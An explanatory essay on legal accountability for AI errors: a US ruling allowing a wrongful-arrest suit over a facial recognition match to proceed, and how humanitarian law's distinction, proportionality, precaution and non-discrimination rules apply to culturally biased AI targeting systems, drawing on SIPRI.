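American courts have begun to decide whether police may act on an AI system's output alone. Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in Kentucky on suspicion of cheque fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer had relied on the match alone. He also alleges that the police department's policy treats such matches only as leads.

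On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss *Osorio v. Kilmer*. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, quotes the judge as writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also found good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. At this stage, Kilmer can't rely on qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights.

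The ruling doesn't establish that Kilmer did anything wrong. He denies wrongdoing, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case normally assumes that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, and a higher court could overturn it. But it weakens an excuse that worries Vagle, who argued shortly before the ruling that police departments could avoid blame by pointing to their good-faith use of software they don't understand.

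The judge's reasoning could apply to translations as well as faces. An American officer who arrested someone only because software had translated a greeting as "hurt them" would also be acting on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. The remark about the warrant may be even more useful, because it suggests that officers should tell a judge when the threatening words in a warrant application come from a machine translation.

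However, weak supporting evidence might be enough to get around the ruling. In the 2017 arrest, officers could have cited the bulldozer as corroboration, although it looked threatening only because of the translation. To prevent such an arrest, courts would have to ask whether the other evidence would still look suspicious without the machine's output. The ruling also concerns arrests, which require probable cause. American police can briefly stop and question someone on weaker grounds, so the ruling may do little to protect drivers whom an AI system flags for unusual routes.

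### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law applies to military systems whether or not they use AI, and three of its principles matter most for cultural misreading. Distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify a target, and cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the attack would break the other rules.

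Different legal rules apply to the two paths to harm that SIPRI describes. If a system mistakes the wedding guests for fighters, the main issues are distinction and the duty to verify the target. If it correctly identifies a commander at the wedding but misses the women and children indoors, the estimate of civilian harm will be too low, and the attack may be disproportionate.

The law judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known at the time, so an honest mistake is not automatically a violation. Much depends on whether they should have foreseen the error and what they did to check. SIPRI argues that officers who act on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias, or without taking further steps to verify the target, breach the duty of precaution rather than the principle of distinction. Negligence may be enough to establish that breach, so nobody has to prove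 that they intended to harm civilians.

According to SIPRI, the duty to take care applies throughout the planning of an operation and arguably covers the design of the systems used in it. An army that chose its data negligently, for instance by using only material from Western media, could therefore have failed in its duty before any officer saw a target. On this view, the army is legally obliged to correct a foreseeable bias if it feasibly can.

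Governments disagree about what due diligence requires, and SIPRI leaves open which measures are legally required and which are only good practice. Some experts it cites think that crude profiles, based on things such as age or patterns of behaviour, are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each target in context. Others reply that the law gives armies broad discretion over how they describe the enemy. SIPRI says this discretion ends where a criterion is unreasonable and leads to foreseeable, systematic errors.

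That makes past mistakes legally important. After the Uruzgan strike, an army could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen someone mistaking dawn prayer for a sign of hostility. It would have a better excuse for misreading a custom that no outsider had recorded, but less so if it had never asked anyone who lived there.

Weapons reviews can find such problems before an attack. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. SIPRI proposes that reviewers check whether a system's data match the place where it is meant to be used and test whether its outputs discriminate between groups. Software that only recommends targets can raise the same problems, but it is less clear that it counts as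 a weapon subject to review.

A review can also come too early. Private companies build many of the underlying models without knowing where an army will use them, and even the army may not know exactly where it will be fighting five years later. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data. It is unclear whether other governments would insist on this, and companies often treat the data as a trade secret.

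Nobody reviews the individual targets of an autonomous weapon, so protection has to come from limits on its use. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted opposed using such weapons in populated areas and wanted to restrict their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as arms depots. They broadly agreed that a weapon unable to recognise culturally specific ways of surrendering could not lawfully be used against people. An army could meet that objection by training the weapon to recognise more gestures only if it could show that the list was complete.

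### Does the ban on discrimination cover targeting?

Humanitarian law also prohibits "adverse distinction", which means treating people worse because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex without an objective and reasonable justification. This includes indirect discrimination. SIPRI gives the example of serving every prisoner the same meal regardless of religious dietary rules. The ban clearly protects people whom a party to the conflict holds in its power, such as prisoners of war. Whether it also applies to the choice of targets is unsettled. Some governments and legal experts have said it does, but most governments have not addressed the question.

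The answer could matter because proportionality applies to one attack at a time. Suppose software overlooks 2% of civilians from a country's majority and 20% of those from a minority (the figures are invented). Each attack might look proportionate on the information available, while the minority suffers far more unexpected deaths over the campaign. A ban on adverse distinction would give lawyers a reason to examine the pattern across attacks as well as each attack.

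SIPRI argues that governments have a duty to prevent such effects even if the ban doesn't apply, because they owe constant care to the whole civilian population. Either way, someone would need records of which groups the software overlooked, and an army that doesn't collect them will have trouble discovering the pattern on its own.
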